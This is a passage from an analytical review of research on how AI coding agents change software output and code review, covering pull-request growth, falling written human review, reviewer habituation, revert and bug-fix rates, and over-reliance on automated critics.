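where *y* is a developer's monthly number of pull requests and α is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in the months when the developer uses AI, and Post is 1 after the order to double output. The estimate of β₁ is 0.354, which means 42% more pull requests. It falls to 0.201, or 22%, in a stricter version that allows for company-wide changes in every single month.

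Both figures average over beginners and experienced users. When He and colleagues also allowed the gain to grow with use, the strict estimate for April 2026 was a factor of 1.46. The rest of the 2.09 therefore comes from something the method can't tie to a developer's own use of AI. With one alternative method, the gain was not statistically significant. That method compares adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, and those people were also speeding up in early 2026.

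The researchers call the results an "upper envelope" because the conditions were so favourable. The company is young, sets no spending limit on AI tools and encourages people to experiment. Even there, adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but only by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, so a company with an old codebase should expect smaller gains.

Making the number of pull requests an official target also gave people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. But the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting can't explain the increase. The study can't show how much of the extra code was useful.

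### Where the extra code went

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times what it had been, while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* reported that human review had fallen from 89% of pull requests to 68%, while automated review had risen from about 19% to about 84%. Those figures come from this study, which also breaks down the human reviews.

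| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

At least 52% of pull requests at the end must have had both kinds of review, since the two shares, 68% and 84%, add up to 152%. Nearly all the decline in human review was in reviews with a written comment. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the total number of pull requests tripled, but gave about twice as many silent approvals. The number of pull requests that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share of that growing total went from 11% to 32%.

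A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, and silent approvals were common before agents. At this company, the share of human-reviewed pull requests with no written comment from a person was already about 56%, and it rose to about 69%. The blogger Voss cites a 2024 study of five large projects in which people approved 64.7% of pull requests without comment. In *Party of one for code review*, the programmer Kent Beck admits that he used to approve changes he hadn't had time to understand.

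Written human review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with such a review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through written review. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

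### What a flat revert rate can show

The merge rate stayed about the same, and the revert rate was flat or slightly lower. As with the Claude Code figures, these rates make it unlikely that lighter human review let through many obvious faults.

Reverts are a poor measure of what the company may have lost by cutting back human review. If review mainly spreads knowledge and keeps code easy to change, as the Microsoft study that Monperrus cites concluded, then doing less of it would hardly affect reverts for months or years. We would therefore expect a flat revert rate whether the lost reviews were worthless or had benefits that take longer to show.

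He and colleagues also report that AI-labelled pull requests were "reverted" 6.7 percentage points less often than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. However, the measure appears to count pull requests that are themselves reverts, not ones that somebody later undid. This distinction makes little difference to the company-wide rate, but the gap between AI-labelled and other pull requests may only mean that people usually undo changes by hand rather than with AI.

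Bug fixes are harder to interpret. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, a developer's bug-fix pull requests were 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The AI-written code may have contained more bugs, or developers may have finally had time to fix old ones. The researchers checked whether developers opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging a change. Bug fixes were 5.3 percentage points more likely after AI-labelled changes, but new features were also 4.8 points more likely, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The check misses fixes by other people and faults that take longer to appear, and He and colleagues call it only suggestive.

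The study has no data on incidents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that Faros AI tracked 22,000 developers and found that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Faros sells software in this market, as Osmani warns, and its before-and-after comparison could reflect other changes. A team can repair an incident without reverting anything, so the increase doesn't contradict the study's flat revert rate, but it is a good reason not to treat reverts as a stand-in for incidents.

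### Why reviewers approve more and comment less

People may also change how they review as they see more agent-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the widely repeated finding that reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and their inline comments fell by 22%. The data come from AIDev, a public collection of agent-written pull requests from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The study covers 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests between January and July 2025.

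The rise in approvals is measured between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, and the fall in comments between the first and last tenths. The change in approvals is larger between the tenths than between the halves.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
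| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Most of the remaining reviews left comments without either approving or requesting changes.

The researchers think the best explanation for the pattern is habituation, meaning that reviewers who have seen many acceptable changes start to approve by reflex. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely, whereas these reviewers also commented less.

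The fall in comments does not really show that reviewers became careless, because a reviewer who reads good code closely also has little to write. The fall is also about what the rise in approvals alone would produce. If approvals never had comments and other reviews always averaged 1.4, the overall average would fall from 1.01 to 0.81 as the share of other reviews fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. The observed average fell to 0.79. This calculation is rough because some approvals do have comments, but it suggests that the fall in comments adds little evidence of carelessness beyond the rise in approvals itself.

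*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, found that the comments people still wrote were about as long, as specific and as likely to suggest an action as before. Reviewers' wording drifted over time, but in a different direction for each person. These findings are weak evidence against fatigue, since tired reviewers might be expected to write vaguer comments, though they might also just write fewer.

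Better code could explain much of the change. Developers updated all the main agents during 2025, and neither study measured code quality. The first study compared approvals of agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. Reviewers approved the agents' pull requests 7 percentage points less often in January, but 10 points more often by June. So reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient towards all code, but improving agents would produce the same pattern.

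The researchers also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. They fitted this comparison separately for each reviewer, some with as few as ten reviews. A reviewer's experience increases with the date, so the two are hard to separate with so little data. People may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to ask for them, which would improve the patches they saw even if the agent stayed the same.

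Better code probably doesn't fully explain why some agent-written pull requests are merged without comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of these pull requests found no explanation in code quality.

Reviewer fatigue is plausible too. The median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which suggests a growing backlog. According to *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, the software company Salesforce found that the time people spent reviewing its largest pull requests levelled off or fell. Salesforce took this as a sign that reviewers could no longer engage properly with every change. However, reviewers evidently don't approve all AI-generated code without scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated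 code than on human-written code.

People may also review less carefully because a review agent has already read the code. The AIDev studies did not test this. At the company He and colleagues studied, written human review declined as automated review spread, but each reviewer's load doubled over the same period, so it is unclear whether the decline came from trust in the automated review or from lack of time.

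The AIDev figures also leave out the most extreme change in behaviour, when someone stops reviewing agents' work and just merges it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the agent-written pull requests in the collection received no review.

### Whether automated reviews make people miss more bugs

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on changes to whole repositories to test whether people search less carefully after reading an automated review. The closest evidence comes from two studies. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers tended to look only at the code GPT-4 had flagged. In OpenAI's study, contractors using CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone. Both results are consistent with people relying too much on the critic, but neither shows what share of the bugs it missed people still found.

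That share matters most when the critic is weak. Suppose the critic finds a share *a* of the bugs, and a person who has read its review finds a share *h* of the rest. Together they find

*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

The table compares this with a person who would find 40% of the bugs alone, assuming that the person fixes every bug the critic correctly reports.

| Critic finds | Person still finds 40% of the rest | Person finds only 10% of the rest |
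|---|---|---|
| 60% of bugs | 76% | 64% |
| 20% of bugs | 52% | 28% |

Over-reliance on the stronger critic wastes 12 points of possible benefit, but the person and critic together still catch far more than the person would alone. With the weaker critic, they do worse than the person would alone. A team with a good review agent might therefore keep a steady revert rate even if its people had become careless. The bugs that still got through would be the ones the critic can't recognise, such as those a reviewer can spot only by knowing why somebody wanted the change.

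To measure how seeing a review agent's comments first affects human reviewers, a company could use past changes with bugs that the agent had missed. It would randomly assign half the reviewers to see the agent's comments first and half to write their own review first. If the second group finds 40% of these bugs, detecting a fall to 30% in the first group would take about 350 reviews in each group. A laboratory study would struggle to collect that many, but a company that merges thousands of pull requests a month could do so.

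### What people still contribute

Human reviewers find bugs, but they also know what a change is for, judge whether it suits the design of the system, learn how the code works and take responsibility for it. Researchers have measured only some of this well.

The evidence on knowledge of intent is indirect. Yang and colleagues' review agent found fewer bugs in a company's private code, where finding them more often required knowledge from outside the change. Someone who had worked on the product might have had that knowledge, but the study didn't test people on the same bugs. *Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. Before approving, they gave more weight to their own reasoning about the code than to tests or explanations. They also cared about the expertise of the person who had prompted the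 agent. These answers are self-reported, and the AIDev figures suggest that reviewers may behave differently under pressure.

The evidence for human review is strongest for judging design and maintainability. In METR's study, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, often because of poor code quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agent-written pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, refactoring and style as well as correctness. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study that found more redundancy and technical debt per change in agent-written code than in human-written code. It is less clear how much of that redundancy and debt human review removes. Measuring this would require comparing the later cost of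 maintaining code that people had reviewed with that of similar code they had not.

Developers' shared understanding of the code is almost unmeasured. Osmani says teams used to learn how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading one another's changes. He et al. acknowledge that their data can't show what developers stop learning when a machine takes over the review. By the end of the study, about a third of the pull requests at their company had no human reviewer other than the author, and an agent had written most of the code. If one of those changes fails at night, the engineer on call may be the first person to read it closely. Companies could measure the effect by comparing how long engineers take to diagnose faults in code that a second person reviewed and in code that only the author reviewed.

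A company can make whoever merges a change answerable for it, as the Claude Code team does, so responsibility doesn't strictly require review. Practitioners in the survey wanted it stated clearly who owned an AI-written change, but it isn't known whether naming an owner reduces faults. A recorded approval doesn't prove that a responsible person read the final code. In the 2024 study that Voss cites, authors more often added commits after approval when the approval had no comments, so the approver had never seen some of the merged code.
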